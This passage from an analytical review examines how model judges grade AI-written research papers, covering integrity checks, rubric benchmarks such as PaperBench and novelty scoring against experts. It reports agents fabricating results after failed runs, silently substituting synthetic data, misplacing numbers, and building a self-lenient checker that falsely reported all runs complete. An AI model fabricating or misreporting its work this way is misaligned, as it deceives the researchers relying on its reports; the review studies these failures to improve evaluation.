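With only the paper, the model did no better than guessing overall. Part of its improvement when it also saw the code and logs came from the test's design. The systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the team inserted these flaws by hand. For leakage, the team changed the code and logs, and the manuscript may have contained no sign of the flaw. But accuracy also rose by 15 points or more for easy benchmarks and selective reporting, which the systems did produce on their own.

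In one run, Agent Laboratory created a synthetic dataset instead of using the one supplied. The reason recorded in its log was faster prototyping. The finished paper didn't mention the change, so even a careful reader could miss it.

Even with every file available, the judge caught only 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 projects had a given flaw, it would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound projects, so a person would have to check every flagged project. The prompts also told the model which flaw to look for and how to recognize it. A reviewer with the same files but without that guidance would probably notice less.

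### Fabricated results in MLR-Bench

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave their judge both the paper and its experiment code from the start. Their benchmark contains 201 research tasks taken from machine-learning workshops, and they produced full papers for ten of them. The judge, MLR-Judge, uses two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model scores the paper from 1 to 10 for clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality, and MLR-Judge averages the two models' scores. The soundness rubric explicitly covers whether the results are real or fake.

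Claude Code ran the experiments, and in 8 of the 10 tasks it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Often a run failed and the agent made up plausible numbers instead, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate. Ten tasks with an agent from early 2025 are not enough to estimate how often this happens now. ResearchArena later reported lower figures for Claude Code, but its tasks and definitions differ.

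MLR-Judge found more of these cases than the human reviewers did because it inspected the code and logs. The humans also had the code but mostly read the papers, and they caught results that looked implausible. One objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, not the 0.65 the paper reported. MLR-Judge gave the papers an average soundness score of 3.73, and the humans gave them 4.42.

Papers that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote around Claude Code's experiments averaged 3.80 for soundness, but 7.65 for clarity and 6.90 for novelty. These scores don't necessarily conflict, but someone who looked only at clarity and novelty would have no warning that most of the results were worthless.

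To validate the judge, Chen and colleagues recruited ten people who had reviewed for major machine-learning conferences. Two of them scored each paper with the judge's rubric. Chen and colleagues then compared the gap between the judge's and a human's scores with the gap between two humans' scores, and found no statistically significant difference on any of the five scores. They describe this as high agreement, which overstates the result. A small sample can easily miss a real difference, and if the two humans often disagreed, an inaccurate judge could differ from them no more than they differed from each other.

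The averaging also conceals a large disagreement between the two models. An appendix compares the team's own system, MLR-Agent, with The AI Scientist on the same ten tasks:

| Overall score | MLR-Agent | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| MLR-Judge (average) | 3.95 | 4.25 |

Each model strongly preferred a different system, so averaging their scores makes the two systems look nearly equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also powered the Claude Code agent that ran MLR-Agent's experiments, so it was partly grading its own work. Self-preference could explain some of the reversal, but ten tasks are too few to tell.

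### Real numbers in the wrong place

A reported number can be wrong without being invented. *Beyond fabrication* reanalyzes the integrity checks from *Into the Unknown*, which only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, most often found that the paper did not match the work. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they agreed with the code, 38% of the checks on whether a number traced back to recorded output, and only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. In one typical case, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

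The team then tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions to their sources. It excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, it traced 158 to the right result and 47 to a different experiment, metric or run, and found no source in the files for 6. After adjusting for how it drew the sample, the team estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place. For example, some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of several. A number with no source wasn't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated it without saving it.

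This finding rests on one benchmark and on labels from members of the research team. Two of them labeled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89.

Searching the files for a reported value does not reliably catch misplaced numbers, and this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The team therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file, then checks whether slightly different values would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correct. But it certifies only about 23% of reported results, and most of the rest turned out to be traceable, so the lack of certification is poor evidence that a number is wrong.

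Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, recognized more of the traceable numbers than the program did, nearly all of them, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. A model with access to the files can still fail to notice that a number belongs to another experiment.

An integrity verdict may also depend on which numbers the judge checks. GPT-6 Astra applied only two or three traceability checks per submission. It gave papers by the Opus 5.5 agent an average integrity score of 93%, but the program could certify only 14% of the numbers in them. The agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same integrity score, and the program could certify 63% of its numbers. The team suspects that the Opus agent reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest.

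*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that review focus mainly on such links. A conference would generate its own account of each submission from the code, with a table connecting every claim to its evidence, and authors could not edit the account directly. The paper includes a worked example but no trial of the proposal.

### Repeating the verdict and changing the judge

GPT-6 Astra gave fairly consistent verdicts when it graded each of the 135 submissions four times. All four verdicts were identical on 90% of the individual checks, and the overall integrity verdict changed between repeats for 11 submissions.

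GPT-6 Astra agreed less well with another company's model. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions with the same prompt and rubric and passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30 (kappa of about 0.39), and kappa on individual integrity checks was 0.38. A published pass rate therefore depends partly on the judge, and comparing pass rates from different judges could be quite misleading.

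Both judges still ranked OpenAI's agents cleanest, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. The second judge was an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's lead is unlikely to come from a bias in GPT-6 Astra toward its own company.

The evidence on favoritism by the second judge is less clear. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra toward every group, and its failure rate was lower by 8.6 percentage points for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 for the open-weight ones and 2.2 for OpenAI's. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different restrictions on file access, so even a significant difference could not have been attributed to the vendor alone. The team did not settle the disputed checks by hand, so it isn't known which judge was right more often.

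### What an artifact check leaves open

ResearchArena's human inspectors were the study's authors, and they had read the machine reviews, which could have steered them toward some problems and away from others. They also assessed each paper jointly, so the study did not measure how often two people would have reached the same finding independently.

Nobody inspected the files behind the 200 ICLR papers, so the artifact-aware scores have no human baseline, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generated papers are far below human work. Published human papers contain mismatches too. In their study of Nature-family papers, Kim and colleagues describe a manuscript that claimed 1,000 random iterations of a test, but GPT-5.2 found 68 fixed splits of the data in the accompanying code. Claude Code's 31% mismatch rate is bad, but without the same inspection of human papers, it's hard to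 say how much worse it is than the human rate.

Matching numbers also don't make an experiment well designed, and they have almost no bearing on whether the work is new. One Claude Code paper measured how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The human inspectors found it highly similar to ShapleyPipe, an earlier method that the paper neither cited nor compared with its own. Yet the artifact-aware reviewers, whose guideline told them to run at least five online searches before judging novelty, gave it an average of 5.3, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher.

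## Compliance scores checked against the scientists who set the task

A paper that matches its own files meets only part of what compliance requires. A task may also call for a particular dataset, a fair comparison with an older method or an answer to a stated scientific question, and an agent can report its work accurately without doing any of these. Grading all of this in one verdict is hard, so most compliance scores combine separate verdicts on narrow rubric items. The people who set the task can say whether a paper did it, so the scores can be checked against their judgments.

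### Rubric trees in PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents replicate the experiments of 20 papers from ICML 2024. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without seeing the original authors' code. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The agents never saw the rubrics.

Each rubric is a tree. The root stands for the whole replication, its branches for the paper's main contributions, and each branch keeps splitting until an expert could check a single item in under 15 minutes. The trees end in 8,316 items, from 69 for the smallest to 1,963 for the largest. The judge gives each item a 1 or a 0, and every node above takes the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

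score of a node = sum of (child's weight × child's score) / sum of children's weights

The score at the root is the replication score. Suppose a tree has two branches, one for implementing the method, with weight 2, and one for matching the results, with weight 1. The items within each branch are equally weighted, and an agent passes two of three on the method and one of two on the results. The branches score 0.67 and 0.50, so the root scores (2 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.50) / 3, or 61%. The weights reflect how much each part matters to the paper, so a branch with hundreds of items doesn't automatically outweigh a branch with five.

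PaperBench has three types of item. Code-development items check whether the source code correctly implements something, execution items check whether that code ran, and result-match items check whether the output agrees with the paper. Before grading, PaperBench runs each submission on a fresh machine and gives the judge only the results files that this run created or changed. An agent therefore gets no credit for a results file that it filled in by hand before the run.

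### Testing PaperBench's judge against human graders

For each item, the judge receives the paper, the requirement, nearby parts of the rubric and the most relevant files from the submission. Grading with OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's time.

To test the judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand, item by item, and compared the judge's grades with their own:

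| Judge model | F1, all items | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues conclude that the o3-mini judge is a reasonable stand-in for a human one. That seems fair for averages over many items, but the judge is weakest on code development, where agents earned most of their points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on code-development items, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on result matches. Its overall score of 21.0% came almost entirely from code-development items, on which the judge's F1 was 0.72. The judge's weakness on these items isn't surprising, since comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether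 code is correct without running it.

Some of the replications in the test also started from the original papers' code, which agents are not allowed to use, so the judge could do better or worse on real submissions. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different answers on different runs. They also leave open how it would handle submissions designed to fool it.

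Human grades are a noisy standard here too. For *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of replications in the social sciences, three people with research experience graded the same 128 rubric checkpoints. Their agreement was 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does but works for more than two raters. If people grading PaperBench items disagreed that often, another expert would have agreed with the judge on some of the items counted as its errors.

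### Replication benchmarks since 2025

Researchers still use PaperBench, but with newer judges. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, at about $832 for all 20 papers, and reported average scores of 31% and 34% for its own agent system with two underlying models. The 2025 test of the judge doesn't cover GPT-5.4, though a newer model probably grades better. The difference between these scores and the earlier 21% could come from the change of agent, the change of judge, or both.

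Replication is much easier when the agent gets the original code, as it does on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent scored above 21% on those tasks in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, extends the from-scratch design beyond machine learning, with 93 tasks in 12 areas such as antenna design and computational chemistry. Ordinary code checks whatever it can, such as units and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol grades the items that need scientific interpretation, using an expert's reference results. Before admitting a task, the team scored successful, partly successful and invalid attempts to confirm that the rubric could distinguish them.

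The highest average score among ten agents was 59%, but no agent scored above 90% on more than 13 of the 93 tasks. Agents satisfy many rubric items without reaching the result, so an average score of 59% is very different from reproducing 59% of the papers.

Some evidence supports PaperBench's use of pass/fail items. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) studied reports by research agents and found that judges matched human graders with an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on pass/fail grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when a middle grade was available. Part of this drop occurs because guessing is less likely to succeed with three grades than with two, so the evidence for pass/fail items is weaker than the 20-point gap suggests.

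### Fifteen open problems and their conditions

Replication rubrics require someone to have already done the experiment. Lee and colleagues wanted to grade work on problems nobody had solved, so for *Into the Unknown* they recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some call for beating an existing method, for example by reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. About half are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

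Each scientist described the direction in two or three sentences and said what a successful paper would need. Claude Opus 5 used this to draft a task description and rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. One edit changed a requirement for improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions to at least four. Another changed a required subsection on computing cost to a paragraph. Others made whole requirements optional. Such details matter a lot when a paper has to pass every item. But editing a draft probably works better for fixing bad items than for noticing missing ones.

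Every problem has two rubrics. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as results that don't trace back to the logs. The direction rubric covers the files the agent had to deliver and the scientist's conditions for success. From these, Lee and colleagues define three tests: integrity, completeness (the required files and records) and sufficiency (the conditions for success). For each test they calculate the share of items passed:

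p = number of items passed / number of items in the test

All items count equally here, whereas PaperBench weights them. Strict grading requires p = 1, so a single failed item fails the test, while lenient grading requires p ≥ 0.9. A submission is valid only if it passes all three tests under strict grading.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, can open the code and logs, as the artifact-aware reviewers in ResearchArena can. It grades each submission four times, and an item passes if it passes in at least three runs.

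### Results under strict and 90% grading

Each of nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They had no time limit, up to eight high-end GPUs if a problem needed them, and up to five relaunches to finish incomplete work. None of the 135 submissions was valid. The last three columns of the table show how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed under strict grading, with the count under 90% grading in parentheses.

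| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Each of the other six | 54–67% | 44–71% | 0 (0) | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–2) |

Under strict grading, 114 submissions failed on integrity, many for more than one reason. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent never did in 68. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 as "not honest". That seems too strong for some of them, since one misreported setting can be enough to fail.

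The strict rule doesn't explain the results of the six weaker agents, because none of their 90 submissions passed even with a 90% threshold. A submission has about 18 integrity items by the counts in *Beyond fabrication*, so that threshold usually allows one failure.

The other two tests mix scientific failures with clerical ones. The judge found inadequate files or records in 128 submissions, for example because the agent hadn't saved a dated plan before running its experiments. It marked only 83 as missing the scientific targets. A dated plan matters because without one nobody can tell whether the agent chose its criterion for success after seeing the results. But "none valid" doesn't show that no agent got a good scientific result. Missing records alone can't explain why no submission was valid either, since every submission also failed at least one of the scientist's conditions for success.

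The agents knew these conditions from the start, so hidden requirements don't explain the failures. In 58 of the 64 runs whose records the team read, the agent had checked its own work too leniently, so an agent's report that it has complied is weak evidence that it has. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four of its planned experiments out of its launch script and then built a completeness checker from that same script. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

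### Comparing the judge with the scientists

To check the judge's verdicts, Lee and colleagues asked each original paper's author to read three follow-ups, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without the agents' names. The scientists said whether each follow-up met the goal of the follow-up direction, what major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and whether it came anywhere near their original paper in scientific quality or impact.

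The team split the answers into separate criticisms and calculated two figures. Coverage is the share of criticisms that at least one rubric item addresses. Agreement is the share of covered criticisms on which the judge's verdict matched the scientist's. The table gives both, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The averaged rows weight papers equally, and the pooled rows weight criticisms equally.

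| | Met the direction | Major weaknesses | Scientific quality and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criticisms | 41 | 133 | 73 |
| Coverage, averaged | 100% (91–100) | 97% (91–100) | 89% (73–100) |
| Coverage, pooled | 100% (91–100) | 94% (83–100) | 75% (52–100) |
| Agreement, averaged | 100% (91–100) | 80% (68–91) | 69% (54–83) |
| Agreement, pooled | 100% (91–100) | 83% (70–92) | 64% (50–80) |

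The perfect agreement on whether a paper met its direction is encouraging, because the scientists had approved the rubrics before seeing any generated paper. But the result is less precise than the 91% lower limit implies. The standard calculation gives that limit for 41 successes in 41 independent trials, whereas these judgments come from at most ten scientists and 15 problems, so a scientist with demanding standards would affect several of them.

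Agreement was also easy to reach. No submission met all of a scientist's conditions, so the judge's overall verdict was negative every time. A judge that automatically failed every paper would have agreed with any scientist who was disappointed by all three. The figures for weaknesses and quality have a similar problem. They start from criticisms, so they show how often the judge finds a fault that an expert also found, but not how often it reports one that an expert would dismiss. The check therefore gives almost no information about the judge's sensitivity.

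The scientists checked only three papers per problem, a small sample, and none came from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the agents that passed the most items. Many of the closest decisions, where the judge was most likely to be wrong, were on those agents' papers, including the only submission that passed both integrity and completeness.

The agreement figures leave out criticisms that no rubric item covers. If those count as misses, the rubric and judge together reproduced about 104 of the scientists' 133 major weaknesses (78%) and about 35 of their 73 points on scientific quality and impact (48%). The rest were either absent from the rubric or graded differently by the judge.

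Lee and colleagues conclude that their rubrics reliably check whether a submission meets the conditions a scientist sets, but that experts are still needed to judge scientific merit. The results clearly support leaving merit to experts. It is plausible that the rubrics check the conditions reliably, but a proper test would need some submissions that the scientists consider successful.

### Grading the same paper four times

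Lee and colleagues also tested the judges' consistency by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. The table shows how often all four runs gave the same answer, with 95% intervals.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% (78.8–94.1) | 57.7% (47.1–68.0) |
| Pass or fail on integrity | 86.5% (78.8–94.1) | 69.2% (57.7–80.8) |
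| Individual integrity items | 87.6% (85.3–89.7) | 92.7% (90.4–94.6) |
| Individual direction items | 89.7% (88.4–91.0) | 94.9% (93.9–95.8) |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items but much less consistent on whole papers. This is possible under strict grading, where a paper that fails any item fails overall. If one item flips from a fail to a pass, the verdict changes for a paper that failed only that item, but not for one that failed eight. Claude Opus 5.5 probably places more papers near the line between passing and failing, since it passed twice as many submissions on integrity as GPT-6 Astra did in the comparison in *Beyond fabrication*.

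GPT-6 Astra's consistency may therefore come partly from its severity. Its four runs agreed 100% of the time on whether a submission passed both integrity and completeness, but they passed none of the 52 submissions, and any judge that rejected everything would be just as consistent. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as their main judge because it was consistent on whole papers, while noting that a consistent judge can still be wrong.

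The same arithmetic applies to accuracy. If a judge grades each item on a 50-item rubric correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it grades all 50 correctly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Under strict grading, almost all of the wrong verdicts are wrongful failures. A flawless paper fails 64% of the time, while a paper with exactly one fault passes less than 1% of the time, because the judge must miss that fault and grade the other 49 items correctly.

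If each item is graded four times and must pass in at least three runs, the flawless paper's chance of passing rises from 36% to about 89%, provided that errors are independent between runs. Real errors also tend to come in groups, since a judge that misunderstands one log file may get several items wrong together. For the same accuracy on items, more papers are therefore graded entirely correctly than the 36% in the example.

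A 2% error rate in the judge would not explain why no submission was valid. The counts in *Beyond fabrication* imply about 79 items per submission, of which roughly 61 concern the direction. Papers by GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, failed about ten of those on average, while a 2% error rate would produce about one failure. The judge's real error rate is unknown and could well be higher, given how often the judge disagreed with the scientists on major weaknesses. A higher rate would matter most for the 12 submissions that met at least 90% of the conditions for success.

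Averaged scores tolerate mistakes much better than strict grading does, because a wrong pass can offset a wrong fail. PaperBench's o3-mini judge graded 83% of items correctly in its test, which is far too few for strict grading, but its average may still rank agents sensibly. However, a paper can get a high average while failing the item that matters most. The rubrics in *FrontierPhysics* combine a few essential items with weighted points for the rest, which looks like a good compromise. With five essential items, the judge in the example would grade all of them correctly 90% of the time.

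### Citing prior work and building on it

Some of what the scientists wanted is hard to capture in narrow rubric items. For example, one complained that the papers didn't tell a story or walk the reader through the findings. The criticisms that no rubric item covered were concentrated in the papers that drew the most criticism, which is why coverage of scientific quality is 75% when all criticisms are pooled and 89% when averaged by paper.

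A subtler failure occurred on an item the rubric did include. The task was to improve on SNAP, a method for approximating the energies of atoms and the forces between them. Two rubric items covered whether published literature motivated the new method and how substantively the paper engaged with that literature. The judge rated both as substantive, with high confidence, citing passages that compared the new method with SNAP and several alternatives.

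The judge had checked that the paper discussed the literature, and the expert agreed that the comparisons were there. But the expert objected that the paper summarized what each alternative did without showing how this earlier work had motivated the new method's design.

Before the agents started, a scientist had revised the item about motivation, but only to widen the range of literature that counted. A paper could still satisfy the item by citing prior work without building on it.

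Lee and colleagues suggest turning such criticisms into new rubric items. A stricter item might require the paper to name a specific shortcoming of an earlier method and explain which design choice addresses it. That would probably have caught this case. But the agents see the conditions before they begin, so an agent could design its method first and add a suitable shortcoming afterwards. A judge reading the finished paper would have trouble telling the difference.

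## Novelty scores checked against experts and the existing literature

In the SNAP case, the paper cited the earlier work, so the judge could at least see it. But novelty also depends on work that a paper doesn't cite, so a novelty score depends heavily on which other work the judge can compare the paper with.

### Three ways to ask about novelty

The simplest judges, such as the Automated Reviewer, rely on what the model learned in training. They can recognize a famous method under a new name but will probably miss obscure work. They also may not check novelty thoroughly, since model-written reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do (*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, 2026).

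A second kind of judge compares the text with papers returned by a search. It can name an overlapping paper, which a person can check. But if it finds no overlap, the idea is new only relative to those papers. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) calls this local novelty and scores it separately from global novelty.

In the third approach, the judge picks the more novel of two ideas, one generated and one human, though even the idea it picks may be old. Experts can make the same choice, so their verdicts are easy to compare with the judge's.

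### Research questions compared with published ones

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* presents RQ-Bench, a benchmark that combines the second and third approaches. The team started with about 200,000 computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026 and kept highly cited ones published in a conference or journal. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that most influenced it, listed the gaps the paper found in that work, and wrote out the research questions it pursued. This produced 1,434 reference questions from 746 papers. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the source paper addressed each one.

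Six models then read the same earlier work and wrote five questions for each case. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on three dimensions. Originality is how far the framing goes beyond the background papers, and gap addressing is whether the question targets a real gap in them. Non-obviousness is 0 for the next experiment any reader would propose and 3 for an angle with no hint in the background papers. The judges were told to ignore everything outside those papers, so all three scores measure local novelty.

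The judges scored each question standalone and also comparatively, with the reference and all five generated questions in view. Either way, the team compared the highest-scoring generated question with the reference, and counted a win only if both judges scored it higher. The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models, were:

| | Non-obviousness | Originality | Gap addressing |
|---|---|---|---|
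| Average standalone score, GPT-5.5's best | 2.08 | 2.79 | 2.98 |
| Average standalone score, reference | 1.55 | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| Standalone win / tie / loss (%) | 27.2 / 59.1 / 13.7 | 38.4 / 44.3 / 17.3 | 53.2 / 45.7 / 1.1 |
| Comparative win / tie / loss (%) | 49.1 / 36.8 / 14.1 | 46.0 / 37.8 / 16.2 | 63.4 / 33.1 / 3.5 |

On non-obviousness, GPT-5.5's win rate rose from 27.2% to 49.1% when the judges saw the questions side by side, while its loss rate barely changed. The team concludes that judges tend to break ties in favor of generated questions. That fits GPT-5.5, but for Qwen3-30B, the weakest model, the loss rate rose more (44.3% to 51.9%) than the win rate (15.5% to 20.4%). Side-by-side scoring seems to strengthen whatever preference the judges already have.

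The comparison with experts is more informative than the win rates, which alone aren't evidence of bias because five generated questions compete against one reference. If all six were equally good and a judge never gave ties, the best of the five would beat the reference 5/6 of the time (83%).

### Experts and judges on the same 50 cases

Two experts compared the reference with GPT-5.5's best question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They used the judges' rubric for non-obviousness.

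| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

In one case the background paper was about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's research question was what changes AlphaZero would need to learn shogi under a particular rule about entering kings. The reference question was how tree search could help train language models to reason. Both experts chose the reference question, but both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

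The next table shows how often each pair of raters agreed. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
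| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |

Overall, the judges lean the opposite way from the experts, and a judge's verdict on a particular case is almost useless for predicting an expert's. But the experts' kappa with each other is only 0.21, and with 50 cases its margin of error includes zero. Expert 1 preferred the reference by 39 cases to 7, which is too wide a margin to be chance, but Expert 2's preference for it, by 28 to 19, could be chance.

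The design probably exaggerates the disagreement. The judges' scores presumably decided which of GPT-5.5's five questions counted as best, so the experts saw the ones the judges were most likely to overrate. The references also come from highly cited papers, so a question can lose to one and still be reasonably novel. Gemini 3.1 Pro worded the references, which may have made them read better than the original versions. But this also makes self-preference an unlikely explanation for Gemini's verdicts, since it mostly chose GPT-5.5's questions over references it had worded itself.

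A more serious problem is that the generating models had to ground every question in a gap they had found and avoid themes from outside the background papers, but the references did not have to follow these rules. The AlphaZero reference, for example, brings in language models, and the instructions barred the generating models from making that kind of addition.

### Asking about narrowness

Experts complained that many generated questions were small tweaks. Text similarity couldn't explain this, because the reference questions were slightly closer to the background papers than the generated ones were. The team therefore had the judges score source-boundedness, which is how much a question depends on one background paper's own method, data or results. GPT-5.5's least source-bound questions averaged 1.17 on a 0–3 scale, compared with 0.47 for the reference questions.

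On the 50 expert cases, Gemini rated the reference as less source-bound 82% of the time and DeepSeek 90%. Gemini's verdicts matched expert 1's choices on non-obviousness in 72% of cases and expert 2's in 46%, while DeepSeek's matched them in 76% and 50%. All four agreement rates are well above those obtained when the judges scored non-obviousness directly.

Asking about narrowness moved the judges toward the experts' overall preference for the reference, but it didn't show that the judges could tell which generated questions the experts would like. A rule that always picked the reference would have matched expert 1 in 78% of cases and expert 2 in 56%, more often than either judge did. The results therefore don't support the team's claim of strong evidence that narrowness drives the experts' judgments.

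The team also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions from a prompt without the constraining instructions. The new questions scored 0.47 for source-boundedness, down from 1.00 and equal to the references, but Gemini also scored them lower for non-obviousness, at 1.46 instead of 1.81. On 50 of these cases, the experts still preferred the reference 62% and 56% of the time. Gemini preferred the generated question in 50% of cases and the reference in 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split. The gap between judges and experts narrowed, so the original instructions probably caused some of it.

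### How one sentence in the prompt changes the verdict

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' novelty verdicts change when the request for them changes slightly. They took ideas from ICLR 2026 abstracts, with the results removed. The novel ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth with the opposite reviews. For a third group, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the name of a research area and asked it for a novel idea.

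The test assumes that these generated ideas are less novel than the top human ones. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea. The strongest comparative judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs.

Six judges then classified single ideas as novel or not, and were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 when humans wrote all the ideas and from 0.65 to 0.89 when the less novel ones were machine-generated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest both times. However, the novel papers were also the highest-rated ones, so a judge could score well by recognizing strong papers in general.

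The comparative verdicts were much less stable. One prompt stated that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, switching from the first prompt to the second cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. For each pair where the verdict changed, at least one of the model's two answers must have been wrong, whatever the correct labels are.

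Testing on human-written papers would have hidden the problem, because GPT-5.4 would have looked like the steadier judge. On pairs of human-written papers, the same change moved its accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Prompt sensitivity matters most to developers who use a judge to show that one idea generator beats another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker generator from the same family, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A reported novelty gain smaller than that could easily come from the choice of prompt.

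### Expert ratings of whole ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected the best-known expert ratings. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to write one idea each, and built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in a common style, and 79 experts scored them blind. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

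Si and colleagues tested whether model judges could tell the top quarter of ideas, ranked by average expert score, from the bottom quarter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they split the human reviewers into halves and tested one half against the other, accuracy was 56.1%. The best model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet making pairwise comparisons, reached 53.3%. The others ranged from 43.3%, for the 2024 version of The AI Scientist's reviewer, to 51.7%.

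The gap between 53.3% and 56.1% means very little, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 60 ideas, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points. Neither the judges nor the experts did much better than guessing. The same Claude judge had picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of ICLR pairs, so its success on conference papers didn't carry over to ideas. The models date from 2024, and the scores appear to be for overall merit. But novelty correlated with the overall score at 0.73, so a judge that tracked novelty well should have done better.

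*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) gives a more favorable result. Its novelty scorer differed from individual experts by 1.70 points on average, about as much as the experts differed from each other (1.73). Middling scores could again produce this result without human-level judgment. If scores are roughly normal and two raters correlate below 0.5, as the human reviewers in Jiang and Ng's ICLR data did, a judge that gave every idea the average score would differ from the raters less than they differ from each other.

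Model judges seem to tend toward middling-to-high novelty scores. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models given an idea, related papers and a five-level rubric mostly chose levels 3 and 4. They avoided the label "not novel", apparently because they kept looking for something new even when there was nothing.

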